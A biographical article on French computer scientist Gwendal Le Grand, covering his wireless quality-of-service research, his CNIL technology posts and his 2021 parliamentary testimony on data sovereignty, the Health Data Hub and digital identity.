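# Gwendal Le Grand: from computer-network research to the CNIL and the European Data Protection Board

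## His career in brief and his research on computer networks

Gwendal Le Grand is a French computer scientist who became a senior data protection official. He earned his doctorate in Paris in 2001 for research on wireless networks, taught networking and security at an engineering school, and then worked for public bodies that oversee the use of personal data. He was also a member of the CNPEN, France's pilot committee on digital ethics.

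| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| To September 2001 | Doctoral researcher at LIP6, University of Paris 6 (first paper 1999, doctorate July 2001) |
| Early 2000s to about 2007 | Associate professor in networking and security at ENST, Paris |
| Until 2019 | Technology posts at the CNIL |
| 2019 to 2021 | Deputy secretary-general of the CNIL |
| Since October 2021 | Secretariat of the European Data Protection Board |

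The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile *Gwendal Le Grand* describes him as head of activity for enforcement support and coordination at the European Data Protection Board. A later profile, *Le Grand*, from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference, lists him as deputy head of the board's Secretariat.

A 1978 law created the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), the French data protection authority. Data protection authorities are independent public bodies that supervise the use of personal data and can investigate and impose fines. In the EU, they enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Before 2018 they met in the Article 29 Working Party. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it, and the authorities now use the Board to agree on guidance and settle disputes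 over cross-border cases. According to CPDP, the EDPB Secretariat gives legal support for drafting documents, runs the IT systems through which the authorities communicate, handles the press and organises meetings. Its staff do not vote on the Board's decisions.

### The thesis and the problem of moving users

Le Grand wrote his thesis, *Qualité de service dans les environnements internet mobile*, at the computer science laboratory LIP6 under the supervision of Éric Horlait. In networking, quality of service means guaranteeing some traffic a given speed, delay or priority. He defended the thesis on 11 July 2001. The English version of LIP6's *LE GRAND Gwendal* gives the date as 07/11/2001, which could be read as 7 November, but the Chinese version has 2001-7-11, and both biographies put the doctorate in July. He left the laboratory on 1 September. His first listed paper, from 1999, was on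 the behaviour of a WaveLAN network, an early product of the IEEE 802.11 family, now known as Wi-Fi.

Routers on the Internet of that time handled almost all traffic on a "best effort" basis, forwarding what they could and dropping the rest. This works well for e-mail but badly for telephone calls. One remedy was RSVP, a 1997 protocol that lets an application reserve capacity on each router between sender and receiver. The call starts once every router has made the reservation.

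Such a reservation applies to a single path, but a mobile user's path changes. When the user moves from one access point's range to another's, packets travel over a new last stretch, where no router has reserved resources for them. The old stretch stays reserved for a minute or more, though nobody is using it. The user can request a new reservation only after arriving, when the new cell (the area that one access point covers) may already be full. Mobile IP, the protocol that lets a device keep its address as it moves, adds to the problem because it forwards packets to the new location inside other packets, so the routers along the way cannot identify which flow they are carrying.

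Another problem is that all stations in the cell transmit on one channel, so no single machine queues all their packets and sets the order in which they are sent. If one station floods the channel, the others lose their throughput, whatever the upstream routers guarantee.

### From CLEP to MIR

Horlait already had an answer for shared cables. Horlait and Bouyer (1999), in *CLEP (Controlled Load Ethernet Protocol)*, put a filter on each station that limits how fast it may send, and had the stations adjust those limits among themselves. Every station periodically broadcasts four things: its current rate for ordinary traffic (Rbe), its total rate for reserved traffic (Rpriv), the minimum it wants to keep for ordinary traffic (Rmin), and a flag if it needs more. Each then works out the free capacity from the same table:

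Rfree = (Rmax − Σ(Rbe + Rpriv)) / N

Here Rmax is the capacity of the link and N the number of stations asking for more. A new reservation that fits into Rfree goes through at once. A larger one makes the free capacity negative, and all stations then shrink their ordinary traffic, each in proportion to how far it stands above its minimum. If that frees enough room within a set time, the reservation stands, and otherwise it fails. Some requests are too large to satisfy even with all ordinary traffic at its minimum, and the stations reject these outright. (The draft prints that limit as Σ(Rpriv + Rmin), presumably a slip for Rmax minus that sum, since the printed rule would turn away large requests on an idle network.)

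Horlait and Bouyer claimed that a station will statistically get close to its allotted rate as long as the rates add up to less than the link can carry. They did not guarantee that rate, because packets can still collide. Two stations that ask at the same moment may both fail where one could have succeeded, in which case, under the draft, they try again after a short random delay. Horlait and Bouyer had a patent and a working implementation on the NetBSD operating system. They submitted the draft to the IETF, the Internet's standards body, but it expired without becoming a standard.

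In an invented example, a wireless cell carries 5 Mbit/s, and four laptops each send ordinary traffic at 1.2 Mbit/s, with a minimum of 0.2 each. A fifth device asks for 1 Mbit/s for a video call. Only 0.2 is free, so each laptop drops to 1 Mbit/s, which frees exactly enough for the call. (This leaves out the draft's small safety margins.) The caller then walks into the next cell, also of 5 Mbit/s, where other people have already reserved 4.5. The call loses its guarantee there, because at most 0.5 remains and reducing ordinary traffic cannot free any more.

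In *Providing quality of service in mobile environments with MIR*, Le Grand, Ben Othman and Horlait (2000) describe the Mobile IP Reservation Protocol (MIR), an adaptation of CLEP that supports mobility and gives mobile terminals quality-of-service guarantees. Its algorithm lets each cell operate separately, so the stations in the cell that a user enters handle the move. Le Grand and his colleagues also found that MIR performs well without RTS/CTS, the optional exchange in which a Wi-Fi station requests the channel and waits for clearance before it transmits. That is plausible, since stations that already keep their total traffic below capacity have less need for a second mechanism against collisions, and each exchange uses airtime. They presented the paper in Singapore in September 2000, and a longer French one, *Réservation de ressources dans un environnement mobile avec MIR* (2000), in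 Toulouse the following month.

When cells decide separately, the caller in the illustration can still reach the second cell and find no capacity there. Le Grand and Horlait addressed this problem in two 2001 papers. They presented *An End-to-End QoS Architecture for Mobile Hosts* at a conference in San Francisco in April. In *A predictive end-to-end QoS scheme in a mobile environment*, the network reserves capacity in advance in the cells where the user is likely to go. MIR managed the wireless part, and a hierarchical form of Mobile IP handled movement within a region. Diffserv, which sorts packets into a few classes without keeping a reservation for each flow, covered the rest of the route.

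When a network reserves capacity in advance for a visitor who never comes, nobody else can reserve that capacity. Better predictions reduce this waste. The paper's index terms include a Markov chain model, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and "statistical bandwidth guarantees", which suggests that Le Grand and Horlait accepted some probability of a wrong guess.

Three years after the first paper on MIR, researchers were still studying how much the protocol helped. Mokdad and Othman (2003) set out to show its benefit in *Performance evaluation of MIR (mobile IP reservation protocol)*. They found that the number of cells, buffers, calls and handovers made the full Markov chain too large to solve numerically, and proposed a network of smaller interacting automata instead. The evaluation was not independent, since Ben Othman was one of MIR's three designers.

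### Differentiated services on a shared medium

Le Grand's other line of work at LIP6 concerned the channel itself. *Differentiated Services over Shared Media*, which he wrote in 2001 with Pascal Anelli, a colleague at the laboratory, addresses a problem in shared networks. When stations offer more traffic than the medium can carry, total throughput falls instead of staying at its maximum, which makes capacity hard to guarantee. Anelli and Le Grand proposed a distributed algorithm to keep throughput steady and so support Expedited Forwarding, the Diffserv class for delay-sensitive traffic.

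Anelli (2012), in *Des aléas de la communication*, a memoir on his own research, explains that CLEP reserved capacity for a single flow without sharing it. In one simulation, a station reserved capacity at 320 seconds but began to send 100 seconds later, and the network's total throughput dropped in between. (In the cell above, a caller who had reserved 1 Mbit/s but not yet dialled would leave a fifth of the channel idle.) Under the new scheme, DS-CLEP, each station has one allowance for all its priority traffic, and its ordinary traffic can use whatever is left of it. Stations broadcast their average demand and compute a max-min fair share, which meets small demands in full and divides the rest equally among the larger ones. In the same simulation, ordinary traffic settled at its fair rate faster than before, and the medium stayed well used whether or not the priority flow was active.

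Anelli presents DS-CLEP as his own proposal, built on Horlait's patent, and cites two conference papers he wrote with Le Grand, from 2001 and 2002, for its evaluation. Le Grand therefore helped test DS-CLEP, but how much he contributed to the idea is uncertain.

The two continued this work after Le Grand left LIP6. Le Grand, Bernd Wolfinger and others studied a variant for wireless networks that saves messages by having a station announce a change only when its priority traffic crosses one of a few thresholds. Anelli reports a comparison from this work, part of Fanilo Harivelo's doctoral research. Four stations sent ordinary traffic to a receiving station, while a fifth sent it a film at a variable rate of up to 320 kbit/s.

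| | Plain Wi-Fi | With DS-CLEP | With thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the channel | 65.67% | 42.82% | 61.50% |
| Collisions | 19% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Signalling | 0% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Mean delay of the film | 53 ms | 6 ms | 9 ms |
| Longest delay of the film | 1,881 ms | 35 ms | 58 ms |

DS-CLEP removed a delay of almost two seconds, long enough to make live video useless, but it also reduced the traffic the channel carried by about a third. The thresholds recovered most of the lost traffic and added a few milliseconds to the average delay.

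The field then lost much of its urgency. According to Anelli, such controls became less relevant on Ethernet because links got faster and switches gave each machine its own line. He said the same was happening to Wi-Fi by 2012, where the 802.11n standard of 2009 aimed at several hundred Mbit/s. He acknowledged that demand for guarantees might return with devices that have too little battery power to use all the bandwidth.

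### Network security at ENST

Le Grand taught at the École nationale supérieure des télécommunications (ENST), the Paris engineering school now known as Télécom Paris. His papers from these years move towards security but still cover mobility. The computer science bibliography dblp lists work from 2003 on using policies to manage the protection of critical infrastructure, and on mobile robots that support real-time applications in a wireless network. It also lists a 2005 paper on faster handoff between access points.

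The fullest account of the setting is a set of slides, *A Survey of Network Security Research at ENST* (Le Grand, 2005), a copy of which is on the document-sharing site Sambuz. The title page is dated 6 February 2003 and the footer 19 August 2005. The later date must be right for this version, since the slides discuss "digital security in 2005" and list projects due to start at the end of that year. They describe a computer science and networks department with about 50 permanent staff and as many doctoral students.

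According to the slides, people do not really trust digital systems, hardly anyone uses digital signatures, and the infrastructure for managing encryption keys is too complicated and does not interoperate. Security is also hard to sell because buyers see no return on it. Mobility makes these problems worse because classical security models ignore time and place. The proposed remedy combines traceability, meaning a log of the system's history, with "alibis", which are proofs that witnesses can confirm an event at a given place and time. Fixed points, such as the location of base stations or a trusted clock, would anchor those proofs. Restoring trust, according to the slides, requires people to "reform Internet, prevent anonymity, provide proofs".

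That line is striking from a future data protection official, who spoke to parliament in 2021 on the related subject of digital identity. It is uncertain evidence of what he thought, because the slides present a department's research programme and the views may not be his alone. The slides also list the protection of individual privacy among the stakes and include the modelling of privacy in the research roadmap. One of the projects they describe, Infradio, was a campus wireless network open to permanent staff, regular users and anonymous visitors, with audit rules for attributing actions to those responsible. The department was evidently willing to let people use a network without knowing who they were, so "prevent anonymity" may have meant something closer to accountability after the fact, though the slides don't make this clear.

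The end of Le Grand's post is easier to place within a range than to date exactly. The publication list at the Université de la Réunion, where Anelli had moved, dates Anelli's last joint paper with Le Grand, on self-organising networks, to April 2006. The bibliography *Gwendal Le Grand* on csauthors.net lists at least 18 papers from 2000 to 2007. Among the last is a European research agenda for protecting critical information infrastructure, which came out of CI2RCO, one of the projects on the 2005 slides.

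## Technology posts at the CNIL

Le Grand left the engineering school for the CNIL between August 2005, the date on the ENST slides, and 2007, when the CNIL published its report for 2006. The staff chart in that report, the *27e rapport d'activité 2006*, lists him as head of the IT-expertise service (*service de l'expertise informatique*). His biographies give no starting date, and he may have joined as head of the service or taken it over later.

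The service had only one engineer under Le Grand, Thierry Cardona, who was also listed in the team that ran the CNIL's own computers, and one post marked "N.", presumably vacant. A chart dated 4 May 2011, in the CNIL's *31e rapport d'activité 2010* (2011), lists six engineers under Le Grand. The CNIL as a whole had grown more slowly, from 95 budgeted posts in 2006 to 148 in 2010. The legal affairs service, which belonged to the same directorate, had 18 lawyers.

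The start of his next post, as director of technology and innovation, is harder to date. MLex (2019), in *French data watchdog names Le Grand deputy secretary-general*, called him a former holder of that post but did not say when he took it up. It must have been after May 2011, when he was still a head of service. A separate directorate with a similar name, for studies, innovation and foresight, had been set up at the CNIL in January 2011 under Sophie Vulliet-Tavernier.

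Two of the six engineers on the 2011 chart later took over posts that Le Grand had held. Matthieu Grall became head of the expertise service, according to his undated IAPP profile, *Matthieu Grall*. Bertrand Pailhès left in 2013 to advise a minister and later coordinated France's national strategy for artificial intelligence. He returned in November 2019 to head technology and innovation, according to his IAPP profile, *Bertrand Pailhés*. The directorate's name on the CNIL's September 2025 organisation chart also includes "Artificial Intelligence" (CNIL, 2025).

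### What the engineers did

On 9 February 2011, Alex Türk, a senator and then president of the CNIL, spoke about its service of engineers to OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2011), he called the service "almost unique in Europe and in the world" but named no other authority for comparison.

Türk then said that the CNIL, which already had engineers, had added a directorate because it wanted a body with the clear task of following new techniques and looking ahead. The directorate had its own budget for hiring outside experts, a foresight committee with members from inside and outside the CNIL, and a new laboratory. Türk said that the CNIL had to test and analyse products to prepare the lawyers' work. The CNIL described itself as the first data protection authority in Europe with its own foresight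 directorate, and knew of only one comparable unit elsewhere, in the office of Canada's privacy commissioner.

The expertise service's engineers analysed how technologies worked, estimated their risks to privacy and assessed security measures that might reduce those risks. Their subjects included the Internet, biometrics, electronic voting and RFID, the radio tags in transport cards and shop goods.

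In biometrics, for example, such an analysis could become a legal rule. Organisations needed the CNIL's express permission to recognise people by their bodies, and in 2010 the CNIL granted 706 authorisations and refused three. It distinguished between techniques by whether they leave a trace. People leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, so someone else can lift a print and misuse it. Finger-vein patterns leave no trace and are hard to capture without the person's cooperation. After technical studies in 2008, the CNIL issued a general authorisation for employers who use finger veins to control access to their premises, according to its *30e rapport d'activité 2009* (2010). Employers who met the authorisation's terms only had to declare that they complied.

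The CNIL applied the same reasoning to school canteens. Türk told OPECST that more than 400 lycées had biometric systems at the canteen door, and that the CNIL accepted systems that recognised the shape of an open hand but prohibited those that used fingerprints.

The CNIL's position on biometrics also had effects outside France. In 2004 GMAC, the American body that runs the GMAT entrance test for business schools, discovered that six people had sat the test in place of at least 186 candidates. It began taking candidates' fingerprints in many countries in 2006. In June 2009 the CNIL authorised a palm-vein recognition system, and GMAC undertook to replace its fingerprint system with it in other countries. The CNIL limited its view to the current state of the technology, since a vein pattern stops being a safe choice once somebody can copy it from a distance.

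Advertising screens in the Paris metro counted how many people looked at them. The CNIL inspected the screens and decided that data protection law applied even though the operator kept only statistics, because the system produced those statistics from images that included faces. It said it would reassess whether the purpose was legitimate if the screens began to estimate people's age or sex.

Every appliance has its own electrical signature, so an electricity meter that takes readings often enough reveals which appliances a household is using and when. The CNIL adopted recommendations on smart meters in October 2010. That month it also revised its recommendation on electronic voting and published a guide to data security.

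The annual reports do not credit any of this work to individuals, so the work is weak evidence of Le Grand's own judgement on any one case, though it is good evidence of what his service was for.

### The Street View inspection

Google's Street View cars photographed streets and also recorded the Wi-Fi networks they passed. Wi-Fi access points regularly broadcast identifiers, so a company that knows the access points' locations can work out the position of a phone that receives their signals. On 14 May 2010 Google announced that it had inadvertently captured Wi-Fi signals, and the CNIL inspected the company on site five days later. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *French Data Protection Authority Investigates Google Street View* (2010) reports the preliminary findings that Google had collected e-mail passwords and the content of e-mails. According to the CNIL, no other data protection authority had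 yet obtained the data.

The CNIL also objected that Google had mapped the networks without the knowledge of the people concerned. On 26 May 2010, it gave Google formal notice to comply with the law. It judged that Google had not met its demands in time, and its sanctions panel fined the company €100,000 on 17 March 2011. *FRANCE—Services found noncompliant with French data protection law* (Doulcet and Gelly, 2011) explains that the decision also covered Google Maps and Latitude, a service that let smartphone users share their location.

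None of these accounts names Le Grand, though he knew Wi-Fi well from his doctoral research. The CNIL's inspectors worked in a different directorate, and by May 2011 they had an engineer and five computer specialists of their own, including Cardona, the engineer on Le Grand's first chart. They may not have needed Le Grand's engineers to help read the recordings. Le Grand mentioned Street View to OPECST a month before the fine, but only as an example of the CNIL's inspections.

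### What Le Grand told parliament in 2011

Le Grand attended the OPECST hearing with Türk and spoke twice. (The head of the service still has this role: Florent Della Valle appeared with the CNIL's president in April 2026, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026) records.)

In his first answer, he described the CNIL's tools for dealing with new technology. Its experts analysed new techniques with their European counterparts so that the authorities could give a legal opinion. He cited a recent opinion on behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements by tracking what a person does online. The CNIL could also carry out inspections, and its laboratory let it take products apart and so talk "as equals" with companies such as Apple. He said some manufacturers lent the CNIL prototypes early enough to change them before they went on sale.

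This was an argument for getting involved early. A regulator that examines a product only after its release can order changes, but by then the maker has paid for the design and people's data may already have spread. Le Grand did not name the manufacturers or give an example of a product they had changed. The laboratory was only weeks old, so he may have been partly describing what it planned to do.

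He told the members that it was becoming impossible to escape technology and that information sometimes passed invisibly, as when outside companies collected it on Facebook. He called himself pessimistic about this because the data and the companies handling it were so dispersed. People cannot object to data collection they do not notice, and an authority that inspects one company at a time will struggle when dozens share the data. He did see one benefit in the spread of digital systems, because online public services, such as an electronic driving licence, could make it easier for people to see the data the state holds about them.

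Türk was even more pessimistic. When a senator asked whether anyone could stop the abuses, he replied that he feared not, and he warned of a society in which people lose their anonymity. The CNIL had acted on that concern in January 2009, when it publicly warned the company that ran public transport in Rennes. Travelling on an anonymous pass there cost between 2.5 and 4 times as much as on one in the passenger's name, and the operator had issued 53 anonymous passes and 186,650 named ones. Le Grand had come from a department whose slides proposed to "prevent anonymity" on the Internet, and he now worked for an authority that defended anonymous travel. He did not discuss anonymity in his own 2011 remarks, so they do not show whether his views had changed.

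### The technology subgroup, ISO and ENISA

Le Grand also represented data protection authorities in European and international bodies. A biography from the CCNE, France's national ethics committee, mentions three such roles without dates.

He coordinated the technology subgroup of the EU data protection authorities. In the Article 29 Working Party, the heads of the authorities met in Brussels about every two months and adopted opinions drafted by around 15 subgroups of their staff. A coordinator could therefore influence the content of an opinion on a technology, but the authorities made the final decision. The CCNE and the IAPP both describe the subgroup as the EDPB's. The Board dates only from 2018, so he either took on the role late in his time at the CNIL or began it under the Working Party, in which case both organisations used the newer name.

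He was also liaison officer to ISO/IEC JTC1/SC27/WG5, the working group that writes international privacy standards. The group belongs to a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A liaison officer brings an outside organisation's comments to the group and reports back on its drafts, but cannot vote on them.

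The authorities had wanted a say at ISO since a dispute in 2009. ISO had been working since 2005 on ISO 29100, a standard meant to set common terms and requirements for privacy worldwide. The CNIL found the draft weaker than European rules and often in conflict with them. Companies use ISO standards to show that they follow good practice, and a company could have met this one without complying with European law. In June 2009 Türk, who then chaired the Working Party, alerted the other authorities and the European Commission. The CNIL coordinated the authorities' comments, and a vice-president of the Commission backed their request for a delay.

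In November 2009 the CNIL sent a representative to one of the group's international meetings for the first time. ISO took the comments into account for a new draft and said it would like a formal liaison with the Working Party. Le Grand later served as a liaison of this kind. The CNIL did not name its 2009 representative. Le Grand is an obvious candidate, but so are the engineers under him, such as Grall, who also worked on ISO standards.

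In his third role, Le Grand represented the EDPB on the advisory group of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The group brings together outside experts, including some from industry and universities, to advise the agency. Organisations need to keep intruders out to keep personal data confidential, but security measures such as logging users' activity can also intrude on privacy.

The sources disagree about whom he represented at ISO. According to the CCNE it was the EDPB, but MLex described him as liaison officer of the European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. The discrepancy probably arose because both bodies have the same French initials. The Supervisor is the *Contrôleur européen de la protection des données*, or CEPD, as in the EDPS's *Rapport annuel 2010* (2011), and the Board is the *Comité européen de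 la protection des données*. MLex was summarising an official statement in French, and if that statement used only "CEPD", an English-speaking editor could easily have chosen the wrong body. The EDPB is also the better fit for an official of a national authority, because the national authorities are its members.

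## Deputy secretary-general of the CNIL and his 2021 testimony to parliament

Le Grand became deputy secretary-general of the CNIL on 15 June 2019, according to MLex. The secretary-general runs the authority's staff, while a college of 18 members, four of them from parliament, takes its formal decisions. Jean Lessi had been secretary-general since May 2017 and came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, according to IAPP's *Jean Lessi*. Le Grand, an engineer, therefore became deputy to a secretary-general with a legal background. Bertrand Pailhès took over the technology directorate in November 2019.

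On 25 March 2021 Le Grand appeared before a National Assembly fact-finding mission on digital sovereignty. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2021), is the fullest record of positions he defended in public. Philippe Latombe, the mission's rapporteur, chaired the hour-and-a-half session and asked all the questions.

Le Grand spoke for the CNIL. He thanked the deputies on its behalf, brought two of its lawyers with him and mostly said "we" or "the CNIL" when he stated a position. The transcript is good evidence of the CNIL's positions and how he explained them, but weaker evidence of his private opinions.

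### Sovereignty and the GDPR

Le Grand said that digital technology posed two challenges to states. One was to their capacity to apply their own rules. Public power depends on territory, borders and laws, and he argued that none of these works online because the Internet links places and is not a place itself.

The other challenge, which he called ethical, came from companies that sell technical solutions to social problems. Le Grand warned that choices about how society is organised could then bypass the usual democratic channels, leaving nations unable to make them collectively. He gave no example, but a town that buys software to rank applicants for social housing may adopt someone else's criteria for who deserves a flat without debating them.

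He presented the GDPR as a first decisive step towards sovereignty. It lets data move freely within the EU and applies to any organisation that targets people there, wherever the organisation is. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the one-stop shop, one lead authority handles a company's cross-border case in cooperation with the others. In late 2020, the EDPB had issued its first binding decision in a dispute between authorities, in a case about Twitter.

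Le Grand also called the GDPR an instrument of soft power. He said that countries including Switzerland, Japan and South Korea had updated their laws to keep trading with Europe, and that California and Brazil had adopted comparable general rules for the first time. He denied that this was protectionism.

This answers his first challenge better than his second. The GDPR extends the reach of a state's rules, but it does not determine whether a public service should adopt a vendor's product. For that he relied partly on industrial policy. He wanted Europe to produce its own large digital companies, and argued that building privacy into their products would give these companies a competitive advantage, since 87% of French people said they cared about data protection. He admitted that France's first "sovereign" clouds had failed. Later in the hearing, he said that the French used the large American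 companies' services on a massive scale, which suggests that concern about privacy had done little to change their choices.

### When US law reaches data in Europe

In its Schrems II judgment of July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let companies send personal data to the United States without further formalities. The court left in force standard contractual clauses, the European Commission's model contracts for such transfers. But an exporter who uses them must check whether the destination country's law weakens the protection, and add safeguards if it does.

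Latombe said that companies no longer knew their legal position. IBM had told the mission that the Schrems judgments did not apply to it because its subsidiaries in France were under French law. Google and Amazon had said that the judgments obviously applied to them, despite their Irish subsidiaries.

Le Grand began by asking whether a company subject to US law has custody, possession or control of the data. If it does, the Cloud Act may require it to comply with a US warrant, even when the GDPR also covers the processing. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), on which some US surveillance programmes rely, also allows requests for data stored outside the United States, so keeping data in Europe is not enough to protect it from US requests.

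Latombe raised Watson, IBM's artificial intelligence software, as a test case. Sales staff used it to prepare replies to customers, so it had access to company databases. IBM's American parent held the patent and supplied the software to subsidiaries worldwide. Latombe asked whether that brought the data under US law.

Le Grand said that the patent did not decide the matter and that he would have to see how a company had set up the software. The answer is no if a European company outside US jurisdiction runs Watson on its own systems and no data leave them, but yes if Watson itself processes the data, for example on servers that may be in the United States.

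He added that the user must make sure the software has no back door, a hidden means of access that its developers might have built in for the American authorities. A customer who cannot read the source code will find this hard to check, though he made it sound simple.

His answer also left out the case IBM had raised, that of a French subsidiary of an American group. Such a subsidiary is a European company, but its parent may control its data. Le Grand did not say that IBM was wrong, but his test suggests it was, because the test depends on who controls the data and not on where the subsidiary is registered.

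### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub, officially the Plateforme des données de santé, is a public body that makes French health data available for research. In April 2020 it signed a hosting contract with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. Latombe pointed out that the data were in Europe, the contract contained safeguards and, as he understood it, Microsoft had no access to the encryption key. Le Grand replied that the CNIL was not only concerned about transfers, because a host subject to US law could receive a request for the data even if nobody had agreed to send them abroad. He said the Conseil d'État had confirmed this analysis.

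He was right about the risk. In the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 13 octobre 2020* (2020), the judge found that Microsoft's technical measures did not rule out all access to the data, despite the precautions around the encryption keys. Microsoft might therefore have to comply with a request under section 702, in breach of the GDPR.

Le Grand did not mention that the judge had nevertheless refused to suspend the hosting. The Court of Justice had ruled on transfers to the United States, not on American companies processing data inside the EU. The applicants alleged only a risk of a breach, and the data were pseudonymised, so they did not directly identify patients. The judge also saw an important public interest in Covid-19 research, for which the hub had no equivalent technical means at the time.

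Latombe asked whether the same reasoning would cover a town that put residents' canteen or care-home data on a foreign cloud. Le Grand said it could apply to other systems. But he also discussed Doctolib, which took bookings for Covid vaccinations and used Amazon's cloud. The Conseil d'État had found Doctolib's protection of the data not manifestly insufficient, partly because a trusted third party in France was involved in the encryption. Le Grand first said the court did not regard the bookings as health data. When pressed, he corrected himself and said the court had stated only that the bookings did not include the medical reasons for a person's priority for vaccination. The analysis thus started with exposure to US law, but the outcome also depended on how sensitive the data were and how well the host protected them.

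Le Grand said that the hub's hosting had to move within two years to a French or European provider solely under EU jurisdiction. He called this a fair balance between data protection and research. The health minister had promised the CNIL the change in a letter of 19 November 2020. In a written question to the minister, *Délai de retrait excessif de l'hébergement par Microsoft des données de HDH*, Latombe objected that two years was too long.

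It took far longer. In February 2023 the minister told the CNIL that there was still no technical alternative, and proposed that the hub seek permission for one project at a time on the existing system, as the Conseil d'État (2025) recounts. That December the CNIL accepted Microsoft as host for health insurance data, a decision that the deputy Lopez-Liguori criticised in a question to the government. A law of May 2024 set conditions for the state's use of private clouds, but by February 2026 the decree needed to apply it was more than a year overdue, according to Guardans (2026), in *Are We Ready?*

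In February 2025, the CNIL gave a three-year authorisation to another project on Microsoft's servers, this time for the European Medicines Agency. Opponents challenged it in court and lost. The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 20 mars 2026* (2026) again accepted that American requests for the data could not be entirely ruled out, but found the safeguards sufficient. The CNIL had allowed the arrangement to continue well past the date by which Le Grand had said it must end.

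The dispute also hindered research. Clara Chappaz, a minister, told the Assemblée nationale in 2025 that the hub did not contain the national health data system's data because it lacked a sufficiently secure host.

On 23 April 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) chose the French company Scaleway as its new host. It expects to manage its own copy of the system's main database there between late 2026 and early 2027. Six days later the platform's director, Hela Ghariani, answered questions from a committee of inquiry that Latombe chaired. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026), eight providers had made offers, and none met all the technical requirements, which numbered more than 350. Ghariani said the platform would keep using Microsoft's Azure cloud for another 12 to 18 months because more than 250 projects were running on it and could not stop. The migration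 was still in development in May, according to the platform's *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (2026). On Ghariani's timetable, Microsoft will host some projects until at least spring 2027, more than four years after the original deadline.

### Artificial intelligence

Latombe asked which new technologies, such as artificial intelligence, might leave the CNIL feeling disarmed, and what changes in the law it urgently needed. Le Grand replied that the CNIL was not disarmed, but that AI required regulators to work together more closely. Elsewhere in the hearing, he explained that every sector uses personal data, so the CNIL's subjects overlap with those of the competition authority and others.

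He said the CNIL had begun work on the subject early. In 2017, after a series of public debates, it published a report on how people could keep control of algorithms and AI. He said European and international forums had since adopted its principles. The CNIL published a report on facial recognition in 2019.

The GDPR's principles are technologically neutral, meaning they do not refer to any particular technique. His main argument was that the CNIL's technical staff understood how AI systems work and could, with the help of its lawyers, apply those principles correctly. He had made a similar case to parliament in 2011.

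The argument is most convincing for questions the GDPR already covers, such as whose data a developer uses and for what purpose. It is less convincing for harms that do not depend on personal data, which Le Grand did not discuss. He also did not ask for a law on AI. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it applies alongside the GDPR when developers use personal data.

The CNIL has since had to work out how neutral principles apply to AI. The GDPR requires a defined purpose for any use of personal data, and some people object that developers cannot know in advance everything a model will be able to do. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) keeps the requirement but adapts it. "Developing and improving an AI system" is too broad a purpose, but a developer may name the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible. The rule against collecting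 more data than necessary does not prohibit very large training sets. Companies may also scrape data from websites if they have a legitimate interest and suitable safeguards, but not from sites that use technical means to block it.

Another difficulty is that models can memorise parts of their training data, so the GDPR may apply to the model itself. The CNIL's *AI* (2025) describes PANAME, a project to build software that tests whether a model processes personal data. The CNIL's partners on the project include the French cybersecurity agency and the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms. This arrangement is similar to the cooperation Le Grand had called for, but he had left the CNIL by then, and his 2021 answer does not show that he shaped the project.

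### Against a single digital identity

France was about to introduce electronic identity cards, which an EU regulation required by August 2021. Latombe asked how the country compared with its neighbours. Le Grand explained what a digital identity should and should not do, rather than ranking France.

He said that people do not need one identity for everything they do online, just as they deal with others every day without showing their full civil status. To join a library, a person only has to prove that they live in the town. Some services need proof of age but not a name. He also wanted to know who could see a person's transactions, since whoever runs an identity system might be able to record each service its users visit.

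He said the CNIL supported stronger online security because it protects people from identity theft, but opposed a single digital identity for all services. This position differs from the ENST slides' call to "prevent anonymity".

Proving age without giving a name is difficult in practice. Latombe raised the case of pornographic sites. France's broadcasting regulator no longer wanted them to admit users just for ticking a box. Le Grand doubted that a small card payment would work, and found some of the methods the sites were considering very intrusive. He offered no solution, but said that a working group was studying the question.

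### Ireland, the state and the CNIL's resources

Many large American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads their cases under the one-stop shop. Latombe suggested that it had a conflict of interest, because Ireland benefits economically from these companies. Le Grand neither accepted nor rejected the accusation, but said that the credibility of the whole model was at stake and that some observers found the Irish decisions too slow. The European authorities' view was that the GDPR was sound and needed more cooperation and staff. If national procedure stood in the way, it was the European Commission's responsibility to intervene. As a last resort, the CNIL could adopt urgent measures itself.

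The CNIL had also acted without Ireland in December 2020, when it fined Google over cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device. Latombe called this an unusual method that relied on an old text. Le Grand answered that the EU's ePrivacy directive dated from 2002 but legislators had since revised it. Cookies come under that directive, not the one-stop shop, so each national authority can act alone. The Conseil d'État had confirmed this three weeks before the hearing, when it refused Google's request to suspend an order that came with the fine.

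Some of the figures on fines in the transcript cannot be right as printed:

- It gives a single fine of €100 million for Google and Amazon. The CNIL in fact took two decisions, fining Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Together they account for nearly all of the €139 million that Le Grand gave as the total for 2020.
- It credits the CNIL with more than 550 sanctions and over €300 million in fines "to date". Le Grand had just said that the CNIL issued eight sanctions in 2019 and about fifteen in 2020. The sentence comes in a passage about Europe, so he was probably giving a total for all the European authorities.
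- It says that the maximum fine had risen from €150,000 to €3 million, or 4% of turnover. The GDPR's figure is €20 million, as he had said earlier in the hearing.

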